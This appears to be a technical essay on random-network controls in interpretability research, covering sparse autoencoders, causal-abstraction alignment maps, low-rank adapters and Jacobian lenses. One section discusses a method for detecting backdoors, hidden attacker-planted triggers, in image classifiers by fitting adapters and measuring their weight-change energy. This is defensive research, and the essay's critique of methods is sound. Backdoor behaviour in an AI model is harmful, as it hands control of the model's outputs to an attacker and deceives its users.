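The features of the random models explain why they score so well. In the published sample from Pythia-6.9B, one feature of the step-0 checkpoint fires on the word "trainers", whether it means tennis coaches, shoes or medical training devices. Features from the other random versions fire on "small", on "tasks" or on "Christian". A feature that fires on one word is the easiest kind to predict, provided the explanation mentions the word. (Not all of them do. A feature that fires on "Stark", in "Starkville" and in "Tony Stark", got an explanation about people who possess or have authority over something.)

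To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature spreads its activation over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, in the passages where the feature is most active, its token entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ

A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1.

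Unlike the explanation scores, entropy distinguished the trained model from the random ones. In the trained model, it rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent things more general than single words. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. Features with higher entropy tended to have worse explanations in the random models, but the trained model also had features with high entropy and good explanations, which fired on many different words for a reason the explainer could state.

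Entropy cannot replace the explanation score, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. Its features fired on many different tokens for no reason that the explainer could find, so a network fed with noise would look highly abstract if ranked by entropy alone. The evidence for learning is a feature that covers many tokens and still has an accurate explanation. A study that reports only the average of either measure will miss this combination. Heap and colleagues present the entropy measure as a proof of concept, and it has obvious gaps, such as a feature for the word "the" in mathematical writing, which would have low entropy although it depends on context.

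### Where the sparse features come from

An SAE can do well only if each activation vector is close to a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. The usual explanation for this structure is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each its own direction and using only a few at a time. It is not obvious why a network with random weights would have this structure. Heap and colleagues consider two possible reasons. Text may already have the structure when it enters the network, and random layers preserve it, or random layers may strengthen or even create it.

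The argument for preservation takes two lines of algebra. Let z be a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and let the columns of D be the features' directions, so that the input is

x = Dz

A random matrix W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

The output, Wx = (WD)z, has different directions, WD, but the same sparse z. An SAE trained on Wx could therefore find the same features as one trained on x, such as individual words if each entry in z stands for a word.

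Real layers are not single matrices, so the researchers also tried small random networks with a non-linear step. In the simplest example, they projected three sparse features into two dimensions, where the data points form three arms, and passed them through a random two-layer network. The output still had three arms but fewer points between them, which suggests that the network had made the data sparser.

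A larger experiment used inputs built from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared them with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. SAEs needed far fewer active units to rebuild the structured inputs than to rebuild the noise. After both had passed through a random network, the difference was much smaller, and both sets of outputs were fairly sparse. The researchers found a similar improvement when they passed GloVe word vectors, an older set of trained word representations, and matching noise through a random network.

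They leave open which explanation matters more in a transformer. Sparsity that comes from the layers could help an SAE rebuild activations, but it would give the explainer nothing to describe unless the features were tied to recognisable words. In the noise control, where words had no consistent vectors, explanation scores fell to near chance. So the overlap in explanation scores probably depends on the words, even if some of the overlap in reconstruction comes from the layers. This evidence is not conclusive, because the control's layers were trained rather than random.

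### Replies to the result

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had already found single-token features in a random model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained an SAE on a version of their one-layer transformer in which they had shuffled the entries within each trained weight matrix. Shuffling preserves the exact set of values, not only their mean and variance. Many of the resulting features fired on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or computer code, which the researchers could not interpret sensibly. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

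These findings are compatible with the later ones. Bricken and colleagues looked at the features and saw a difference between the trained and random models, and the token entropies show much the same difference. Heap and colleagues report that automatic explanation scores also separated the trained and random versions of the one-layer model, which fits their observation that the gap is larger in small models. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers came to rely on average scores over models too large to inspect by hand.

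Critics of the 2025 result have also named features that they would not expect in a random model, such as ones that respond to a token's position in the text. This is plausible but needs testing, because a random causal transformer contains some information about position, and an SAE might learn a feature for it. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If random attention is roughly uniform, the output at position n is an average of n roughly independent vectors, so its length shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This makes position clearest at the start of a passage.

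Chess provides better evidence for the critics. According to Heap and colleagues, a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Their explanation is that sparsity in language tends to correspond to meaning. For example, a rare word like "serendipitous" is also a distinct concept. A useful concept in chess, such as a knight fork, is a relation between several pieces, so it need not be rare and no single input token stands for it. If that is right, trained models struggle to outperform random ones on language because so much of the meaning is already in the tokens. Researchers who want to show that an SAE recovers computation would then do better to test it on properties that depend on how the tokens are combined.

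Another reply is that the SAE describes the random network correctly. The network carries the sparse structure of its input forward, and features for single words accurately describe that computation. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and say that SAEs may well capture more in trained transformers than in random ones. This reply defends the SAE as a tool, but it doesn't justify inferring from a high explanation score that the model learned the features, because the score is equally high for a random model, which has learned nothing.

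### Randomising the autoencoder instead of the model

A good SAE score could also have nothing to do with what the SAE learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by keeping the language model fully trained and making part of the SAE random. But the paper begins with artificial data, where the true features are known.

They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and generated each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four popular types of SAE with 3,200 units and a target of 20 active, to match the data. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a reconstruction no better than the mean. A true feature counted as recovered if some unit's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

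When all features were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which activates a fixed number of units for every input, recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

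The low figures in the second version are less surprising given that some features were active far more often than others. Korznikov and colleagues drew each feature's probability of being active from a log-uniform distribution between 10⁻⁵·⁵ and 10⁻¹·². Under that distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that had learned only the common features would therefore have learned much of what it needed for reconstruction. The version with equal frequencies is stronger evidence because differences in frequency can't explain its results.

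Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so the researchers compared each SAE with three partly random versions of itself. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction.

- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.
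- With a frozen encoder, a random projection determines what each feature responds to. Training sets only the activation threshold and the decoder.

They trained these SAEs on 500 million tokens of activations from two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Training took about 12 hours per SAE on one A100 GPU. Besides explained variance and automatic explanation, they used two tests of individual features. Sparse probing finds the single feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a language, from other examples, then measures how well a probe on that feature classifies new examples. Causal editing tests whether altering features can change one fact without changing others. For example, altering the features for "Paris" should make the model output Japan as its country but still output French as its language.

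The results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds, were as follows.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automatic explanation, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The paper's abstract says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline comes this close on all three measures.

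"Match" also overstates the statistical result. Across models, layers and SAE types, Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons for each of three measures. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on sparse probing and in 20 on causal editing. So training the SAE improves these scores, but often by very little. In the table, the frozen decoder gets 87% of the fully trained SAE's margin over chance on sparse probing. Among more than 70,000 features, some will correlate with almost any concept, whatever their directions.

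The causal editing results need more care because the score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others. An edit that does nothing therefore scores about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder collapsed during training and explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52. Close scores in these settings mostly show that the test had little to measure. But at layer 12, the fully trained SAE reached 0.72, and the frozen decoder's margin over 0.5 was only about a quarter as large.

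The soft-frozen decoder matched full training at layer 12, but it is not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction, which is large in a space where unrelated vectors typically have a similarity of 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point has an extremely small chance of lying within this distance of a given true feature, and infer that the decoder cannot be representing such features. However, a decoder direction that cannot match a feature exactly can still have a large component along it. Their results with tighter limits are therefore more persuasive. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which allows a learned component of only 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.691 and causal editing only to 0.681.

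This control tests whether an SAE found the model's own features, whereas a random language model tests whether the model learned the concept in training. All three baselines use the activations of a trained model, and even a random projection of those activations can correlate with a concept the model learned. If a frozen SAE scores as well as a trained one, we can't conclude from the score that the trained SAE found the model's own features, but the model may still have learned the concept. With a random language model, the SAE is still trained. A paper that claims an SAE discovered features the model acquired in training needs both controls.

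### A claim that mostly survived

Nalagatla and colleagues cite the SAE results on random transformers as a reason for wanting a method with no trained dictionary. For a concept such as "metal", their sign-based method takes a set of example words, called anchors, and compares how often each coordinate of the residual stream is positive for the anchors (p⁺) and for the rest of the vocabulary (p⁻). The coordinate's score is

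½ + |p⁺ − p⁻|/2

and a concept counts as discoverable if its best coordinate reaches 0.75. They ran the same procedure for 175 concepts on untrained versions of three models. They also ran a search without labels from 200 starting words.

| Model | Score, trained | Score, random | Concepts found in random model | Features from unlabelled search of random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 | 0 of 200 |
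| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 | 0 of 200 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 | 1 of 200 |

The gaps are large, between 0.16 and 0.19, and in two of the models the random version yielded nothing. The random scores are above 0.5, but so is the chance level when the score is the best of several thousand coordinates. For random sets of 50 words in the trained models, the 95th percentile of scores was about 0.63 to 0.65. The trained scores in this comparison are lower than the paper's main results for the same three models (0.874, 0.877 and 0.854), and the paper does not explain the difference. Using the main results would widen the gaps.

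Mistral is the exception. The one feature from its unlabelled search is easy to dismiss because it groups seemingly unrelated words, such as "widely", "itched" and "installed", and fires on 3.4% of the vocabulary. The 11 concepts are harder to explain. Nalagatla and colleagues attribute the remaining signal to similarities between input embeddings, which they say are stronger with Mistral's small vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. But if the embeddings were also random, words for the same concept would start with unrelated vectors.

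Small samples are another possible cause, because a small vocabulary splits more words into pieces and leaves some concepts with few single-token anchors. If a coordinate is positive for half the vocabulary, it can only reach 0.75 when every anchor has the same sign. With ten anchors, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 512, so about eight of 4,096 coordinates would be expected to pass, whereas with 50 anchors it practically never happens. Running the random model with random word sets of the same sizes, or with a few more seeds, would show whether small samples account for the 11.

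The same control led the researchers to drop another finding from the paper. When they plotted all the coordinates of a hidden state across layers, the plot showed a regular diamond lattice that looked the same for every prompt. Random models for language, images and audio also produced the lattice, so the researchers treated its overall shape as an artefact. Training only made the pattern inside the lattice uneven and pinched.

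The comparison supports the claim that training makes concepts readable from signs. It does not show that the trained layers are responsible, because the random models also lacked trained embeddings. The paper's results suggest that much of this readability comes from the embeddings. In Gemma 3-4B, the signs of the embedding matrix alone were enough to detect all 175 concepts, with an average AUROC of 0.9996, compared with 0.9989 at layer 26.

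## When the measuring tool is itself trained

Nalagatla and colleagues' method only counts signs, so it has nothing to train. Most other tools have trainable parameters, and a tool with enough of them can learn a task by itself. It needs the network only for information about the input, which even a random network provides. For instance, a probe with several non-linear layers could itself learn to compare the two names in a sentence, so its success would not show that the network had learned to compare them.

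Interventions on the model can have this problem too, because many of them have trainable parameters. A probe only reads activations, whereas an intervention changes them and checks whether the output changes as expected. Training an intervention determines both what it reads and what it writes, and with enough parameters it can find activations that push even a randomly initialised network to the desired answer.

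### Swapping activations through a trained map

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) examines this problem in causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. One of its tasks is indirect object identification, in which the model reads text such as "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" and should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm records in one intermediate variable whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name.

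The test needs two sentences, a base and a source. The base is the sentence about Anna and Ben, where the giver is named second. The source is "Carl and Dora found a key. Carl gave it to", where the giver is named first. Copying the variable's value from the source into the base makes Anna the giver, so the algorithm outputs "Ben". A network that implements the algorithm should also output "Ben" when we copy the corresponding part of its activations.

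That part is rarely a fixed set of neurons, so the researcher uses an alignment map, φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activation vector in new coordinates. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to the variable, applies φ to both vectors, copies the assigned coordinates from source to base, applies the inverse φ⁻¹ and runs the remaining layers.

Suppose the activation vector has two numbers and φ turns them into their sum and difference (a 45-degree rotation, apart from scale and a reflection). The sum is assigned to the variable.

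- The base vector (3, 1) has sum 4 and difference 2.
- The source vector (1, 5) has sum 6 and difference −4.
- After the swap, the base has sum 6 and difference 2, which φ⁻¹ turns into (4, 2).

The remaining layers then run on (4, 2), a vector that neither sentence produced. If the network answers "Ben", the swap succeeds. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that succeed, and guessing between the two names gives 50%.

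The usual method, distributed alignment search, finds φ by gradient descent. It freezes the network and adjusts φ until the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map: the identity, which swaps individual neurons; an orthogonal matrix, which is linear; and a reversible neural network, which is non-linear and can have any number of layers.

### Why a perfect map can exist for any algorithm

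Sutter and colleagues prove that a map with perfect IIA exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
- Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
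- The network solves the task.

The proof in effect turns φ into an enormous lookup table. The map encodes each activation vector so that any single coordinate identifies it. After a swap, the coordinates therefore identify both the base and the source, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer. The inverse map then sends this combination to an activation vector that makes the network give that answer, so the network never has to compute the intermediate variable.

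Without a swap, φ⁻¹(φ(h)) = h, so the map has no effect and the network gives its own answer. That answer has to match the algorithm's, which is why the theorem assumes that the network solves the task. A random network does not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover it. But IIA is measured only on swaps, where the map can supply the answer, so a random network can have perfect IIA while its ordinary answers are no better than guesses.

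The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the map. For one algorithm, which copies part of the input, IIA on test data stayed near 50% with every kind of map. On the training data, the non-linear map exceeded 99% when trained on 1,000 examples, presumably by memorising them, but did not exceed 55% when trained on 1.28 million. IIA on the training data is therefore poor evidence about the network.

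### High IIA on random networks

The first experiments by Sutter and colleagues used a small network with three layers of 16 units. Its task is to classify whether two pairs of short vectors match, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With a linear map, IIA for the two equality variables fell sharply in the third layer of the trained network, but with a non-linear map the drop disappeared. A researcher who used only the linear map might have taken the drop as a finding about where the network stores the variables. On versions of the network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five seeds, while guessing would score about 50%.

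Sutter and colleagues then tested indirect object identification on four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models (160 and 410 million) learned the task in training, yet a non-linear map reached 100% IIA on the randomly initialised versions of all four. The two smaller models scored lower when fully trained than when randomly initialised. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes the information in them harder for the map to reach.

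An experiment in an appendix changes how to read the 100%. The main experiment used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names. When the researchers tested on new names, they could no longer find a map that worked on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still reached 100% and the linear map did reasonably well.

A likely explanation is that a map for a random network has to learn separately, for each name, which activations make the network favour it. In a trained network, the later layers can already copy a name from the sentence, so the map only has to change which name they copy. If so, the random network's perfect score depended on how the researchers split the data, and a stricter split was enough to distinguish it from the trained model.

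### Measuring how complex the map has to be

The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the randomly initialised one, so its IIA did not reflect this change. A four-layer map gave similar results, except for a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The linear map came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and its IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy.

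So training reduced the complexity of the map needed to find an alignment, though a complex enough map could always find one even without training. This suggests measuring the simplest map that reaches a given IIA, or plotting IIA against map complexity for the trained and random models. Where the two curves meet, the map is powerful enough to make up for the lack of training, and IIA is no longer evidence of what the model learned.

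Complexity has no natural unit, however. A map can gain capacity through more layers, wider layers or a larger share of swapped coordinates. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without a restriction to linear maps there is no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity, and they note that researchers never settled the same argument over probes. A comparison with a random model can do without a principled balance if it uses the same range of maps on both models, but the size of the gap between them will still depend on the range chosen.

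### The case for linear maps, and its cost

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. The best evidence for this comes from networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to solve a logic task using one of two algorithms, so that the right answer was known. With a linear map, IIA was essentially perfect for the algorithm the network had been trained to use and about 75% for the other. When the network was trained to use the second algorithm instead, the first scored about 65%. With a non-linear map, the difference between the right and wrong algorithms almost vanished.

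Linear maps would be a poor choice if language models often stored variables non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable this way, although small recurrent networks do.

However, a linear map can miss a variable that the network uses. While one network was learning the logic task, linear IIA for one of the algorithms rose and then fell in the last two layers, while non-linear IIA stayed nearly perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network may have first stored the variables linearly and later switched to a non-linear code. Someone with only the linear results might have concluded that the network had stopped using the algorithm. The non-linear results don't rule this out, because non-linear maps often score above 80% on random networks for this task too.

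Linear maps can also produce false results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rule, which English does not have, that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A competent model does not follow this rule, but its activations may have one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that controls the verb, and a linear map can link the two.

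Suppose the first coordinate is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the second is negative when the model will output "is" and positive when it will output "are". A sentence about a man gives (−2, −1) and one about a woman gives (2, −1), so the model outputs "is" after both. We then apply the sum-and-difference map from before and copy the sum from the woman's sentence into the man's. The sum changes from −3 to 1 while the difference stays at −1, which gives (0, 1). The model now outputs "are", as the imaginary rule predicts, although gender has no effect on the verb when the model runs normally.

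The researchers call this a parasite feature, and they found parasite features in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that high intervention accuracy is necessary for a faithful account of a model but not sufficient, even with linear maps.

A random model is not a reliable control for this error. The trained model may have learned a much cleaner direction for controlling the verb, which would make it score higher than the random one even if it had not learned the rule in question. In this example, a better check is to swap between two sentences that are both about women. The sum does not change, so the model still outputs "is", whereas under the rule it would output "are".

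### How much a random network can support

An alignment map only has to redirect a network's answers, but training small parts of an otherwise random network can make it perform a whole task. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the embedding layers of transformers and left everything between them random. The resulting models could do several algorithmic tasks, including decimal addition and checking whether parentheses balance.

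Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, instead put trainable adapters throughout the network. Each layer computes

h_out = βWh_in + (α/r)BAh_in

where W is random and frozen, and training sets A, B and the scalar β. It also sets the output layer and, in language models, the token embeddings. The paper reports that across nine benchmarks this method recovers 96–100% of fully trained performance while training 0.5–40% of the parameters.

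Recovery here is the adapted network's score divided by the score of a fully trained network with the same architecture, without subtracting what guessing would achieve. On a benchmark that predicts whether molecules inhibit HIV, for example, the adapted network had an AUROC of 0.756 and the fully trained one 0.776, so recovery was 97.5%. But guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, which would count as 64% recovery. Measured from chance, the adapted network recovered 93% of the fully trained network's advantage, which is still high, but the shortfall is nearly three times as large.

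The headline result also includes networks that were not random. For two of the nine benchmarks, film-review sentiment and flower photographs, the frozen weights were pretrained. Replacing them with random weights lowered the flower score by about 40 percentage points. A third benchmark, language modelling on Wikipedia text, does not fit the 96–100% range. The largest model, with 900 million parameters, had a loss of 3.95 nats with adapters on random weights and 3.16 nats after full training. These losses correspond to perplexities of 52 and 23, where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. The 96–100% figure for random networks therefore comes from the other six benchmarks, none of which involves modelling language.

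High recovery also doesn't show that the random weights contributed anything. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers replaced the random weights with zeros, leaving only the adapters. With rank 8, accuracy was 96.3%, within the range of 95.4% to 96.8% for networks with random weights. The random weights clearly helped only at rank 1. A zero-weight control takes little compute and separates what the tool can do alone from what it can do with a random network.

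Together, these results show that a task can need far fewer trained parameters than a network contains, but not that a random network can already do the task or that pretraining adds little. Good performance from an adapter fitted to a pretrained model is therefore, on its own, weak evidence about what the model had learned beforehand.

### A claim that passed the control

A better measure may be how much a tool has to change a network to succeed. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, use this idea to inspect image classifiers for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model give an answer of the attacker's choosing. They fit a small adapter to a batch of images and measure its energy, which is the size of the weight change relative to the size of the original weights:

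E = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

If the network has already learned features that suit the images, the adapter should need less energy. But some images might be easier to fit whatever the network has learned, so Arazzi and Nocera also fitted the same rank-8 adapters to randomly initialised networks, with the same data and training schedule. They used four kinds of batch: images from the classifier's training set, unseen images of the same class, images from categories it had never learned, and random noise. The AUROC is the probability that a familiar batch needs less energy than an unfamiliar one.

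| Network | Training images | Unseen images, same class | Unfamiliar categories | Noise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-18, random | 0.0073 | 0.0074 | 0.0073 | 0.0071 | 0.21 |
| VGG-19, trained | 0.098 | 0.097 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.99 |
| VGG-19, random | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.25 |

Comparing absolute energies between the two networks would be misleading. The random ResNet needed about a seventh as much energy as the trained one, so by that measure it would be more familiar with every kind of image, including noise. Energy also depends on the size of the weights and on how strongly the output responds to a change in them, and both differ between trained and random networks. Ranking the batches within one network avoids this problem because multiplying all its energies by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged.

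In the trained networks, both kinds of familiar batch needed less energy than both kinds of unfamiliar batch. The random networks did not show this order, so the claim passes this control, but only as a claim about familiarity with a kind of image. Training images and unseen images of the same class needed about the same energy, so the result does not show that the networks remember particular images. The control also does not test the backdoor detector directly.

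Arazzi and Nocera describe the random networks' AUROCs of 0.21 and 0.25 as chance, but chance is 0.5. An AUROC of 0.21 means the unfamiliar batch needed less energy in 79% of comparisons, so the order was mostly reversed. The noise batches probably explain this. Suppose half the unfamiliar batches are noise and always need the least energy, while the other half are indistinguishable from the familiar ones. The familiar batch then never needs less energy than a noise batch, and needs less than the other unfamiliar batches half the time. This gives an AUROC of 0.25, the same as VGG-19's. Reporting the AUROC without the noise batches would be useful, because that comparison tests familiarity most directly.

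The reversal does not weaken the result for trained networks, because the method's bias without training, if anything, works against the claim, and the trained networks showed the predicted effect despite it. But this argument holds only if the direction was predicted in advance. If a classifier could choose whichever direction worked best, the random ResNet would score 0.79, close to the trained network's 0.83.

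On a dataset with 200 classes, the class that a backdoor targeted needed unusually high energy instead of unusually low, and Arazzi and Nocera switched to a rule that counts a deviation in either direction. Because that rule no longer requires the deviation to be in a predicted direction, it needs its own control.

### Fitting and reporting the tool

The tool has to be fitted afresh to each random model. Carrying over a probe or map from the trained model makes the control too easy to pass, because the tool is suited to activations that the random model does not have. A trained tool can depend closely on particular random weights. Hazan and colleagues trained one adapter with three random networks in turn, to recognise the digits 1 to 3 with one, 4 to 6 with another and 7 to 9 with the last. Changing the network then changed which digits the adapter could recognise, with 97–99% accuracy on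 the assigned ones.

The random model also needs as much tuning as the trained one. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map to the random 31-million-parameter Pythia, the loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then suddenly dropped. Anyone who had stopped at step 5,000 of the roughly 7,800 would have concluded that the random model failed. For the two smallest models, they also had to raise the learning rate and use higher numerical precision to make the fit converge. A fair comparison gives both models the same search over learning rates, maximum number of steps and number of restarts, rather than imposing the settings that suited the trained model.

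Performance should be reported at several levels of tool complexity, starting with the simplest tool that could plausibly work. For a probe or an alignment map, this could mean linear, one-layer and deeper versions, and for an adapter a range of ranks. Arazzi and Nocera did this on backdoored models and found that the adapter identified the target class 48% of the time at rank 1, 96% at rank 8 and 100% from rank 64. The same curve for a random model would show how much of any such rise comes from the tool. (For backdoors, which random models lack, a trained model without one is the natural counterpart.)

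A count of trained parameters should include every parameter that training can change. Hazan and colleagues count 3.6 million trainable parameters in the adapters of their largest language model. The token embeddings were also trained, and the paper's storage figures imply that they contain about 50 million more.

Reporting the network's accuracy without any intervention also helps in causal tests. If the IIA is well above that accuracy, the map may have learned the task itself. Sutter and colleagues sometimes saw this gap even with linear maps.

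Finally, the test data should differ from the training data in whatever the tool could memorise. New sentences were not enough for indirect object identification, because the map could still rely on familiar names. A probe for geography might need new countries as well as new cities, and one for arithmetic might need new numbers as well as new pairs of numbers. The split has to be the same for the trained and random models. Researchers had best choose it before looking at the results, since someone who keeps making the test harder until the random model fails will eventually find a split that favours the trained one.

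## The untrained model as zero point in a series of checkpoints

To find when a model learned something, researchers usually plot a measure over the checkpoints of a training run and look for a rise. If the first checkpoint comes after training has begun, a value the architecture produced before any training can look like early learning. A measure that depends on the size of the weights or activations can also drift for thousands of steps while the information in the model stays the same.

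In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) compared the step-0 checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, with two later ones. For each layer, they calculated the Jacobian, the matrix describing how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. One of their measures, self-alignment, is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for a pure rotation.

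| Layers | Step 0 | End of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Late | 0.98 | 0.86 |

An untrained block adds little to the residual stream, so its output nearly equals its input and its Jacobian is close to the identity matrix, which is symmetric. Training mostly removed symmetry from the early and middle layers, though the late layers were also more symmetric before training. In the final checkpoint, symmetry therefore increases with depth, and someone with only that checkpoint might wrongly conclude that training makes the late layers symmetric.

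In the same study, Fernando and Guitchounts also sorted the residual stream's coordinates into groups with correlated activations, and found that these groups explained the Jacobian better than random groups of the same sizes did. This was already true in all 32 layers at step 0, where the effect was larger than in any trained model they tested, so it is not evidence of learning. They also found that the Jacobian tends to amplify coordinates with links to several groups. This effect does appear to be learned, since it was significant in no layers at step 0, in 14 at step 471,000 and in 24 at the end of training.

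The size of a third finding also depends on which untrained figure is the zero point. In the trained model, a small change at the first layer can affect the final layer in only about 42 effective directions. The untrained figure for the whole stack was about 326, so training reduced it roughly eightfold. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the trained figure as two orders of magnitude below initialisation, but that would require starting from 4,006, which is the figure for a single layer.

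### What the Jacobian lens computes

A zero point can also mislead if the architecture alone can raise the similarity score. The clearest example comes from *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, one researcher's model card (not a paper) accompanying Jacobian lenses for 24 checkpoints of that model.

Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* as a way to find out which words an intermediate activation inclines a model to say. For a layer ℓ, the lens is the matrix

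J = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]

where h is the residual stream, t is a token's position, and t′ is the same position or a later one. E stands for an average over positions and prompts. Multiplying an activation by J estimates its usual effect on the final residual stream, which the unembedding then turns into word scores.

For this model, J is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, or 16.8 million numbers per layer. To track J through training, the card's author chose 32 random directions v of length 1, used the same ones at every checkpoint, and stored only Jᵀv at layer 20. (The card calls these directions probes, but they are fixed vectors, not classifiers.) Finding Jᵀv takes much less computation than finding all of J, because one backward pass through the network gives Jᵀv directly, as *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) explains.

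The obvious way to compare two checkpoints is to take the cosine similarity between their versions of Jᵀv. The similarity between a randomly initialised model and the fully trained one is 0.509, which makes it look as if half of the lens existed before training.

### Why a shared term inflates the cosine

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the lens contains an identity matrix, whatever the weights are:

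Jᵀv = v + (J − I)ᵀv

The first term is the same for every model, and only the second depends on the layers. Write the random model's vector as v + x and the trained model's as v + y. In the simplest case x and y are at right angles to v and to each other, with lengths p and q. The dot product of the two vectors is then 1, which comes entirely from v, and

cos(v + x, v + y) = 1 / √((1 + p²)(1 + q²))

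If p and q are both 1, the cosine is 0.5, although the two models' layers have nothing in common. The formula gives the card's 0.509 if, for example, the random layers add almost nothing and the trained layers add a vector about 1.7 times as long as v. Random layers that add so little would fit the near-identity Jacobians that Fernando and Guitchounts found at step 0.

Subtracting v from both vectors leaves x and y, whose cosine is zero in the simple case. The card's author measured 0.008, which is effectively zero, since unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.016 in size.

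The subtraction also made the curve over training monotone. In the simple case, the raw curve could fall at first. Suppose that early in training the layers add a vector of length 2 whose cosine with the final y is 0.1. The checkpoint's raw cosine with the trained model is then about 0.30, below the untrained model's 0.51, even though the layers have begun to move towards their final state.

The right amount to subtract depends on how the code combines positions. The card's code sums the effects on later positions, so the direct path contributes exactly one identity matrix. If the code averaged them, the direct path would contribute less than v, and subtracting all of v would introduce a new shared term.

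Fernando and Guitchounts made the same correction when they asked whether the symmetry of late layers came from the skip connection. In Llama 3.1 8B, self-alignment reached about 0.70 in the late layers, but it stayed below about 0.20 in every layer after they subtracted the identity.

### Which differences are large enough to interpret

The card gives two measurements of how much the lens varies when nothing of interest has changed. Lenses fitted to the same checkpoint on two separate sets of 25 prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.9870, and because the model was identical, the shortfall from 1 is sampling error. Lenses from checkpoints 1,814 steps apart, after training had converged, had a cosine similarity of 0.9735.

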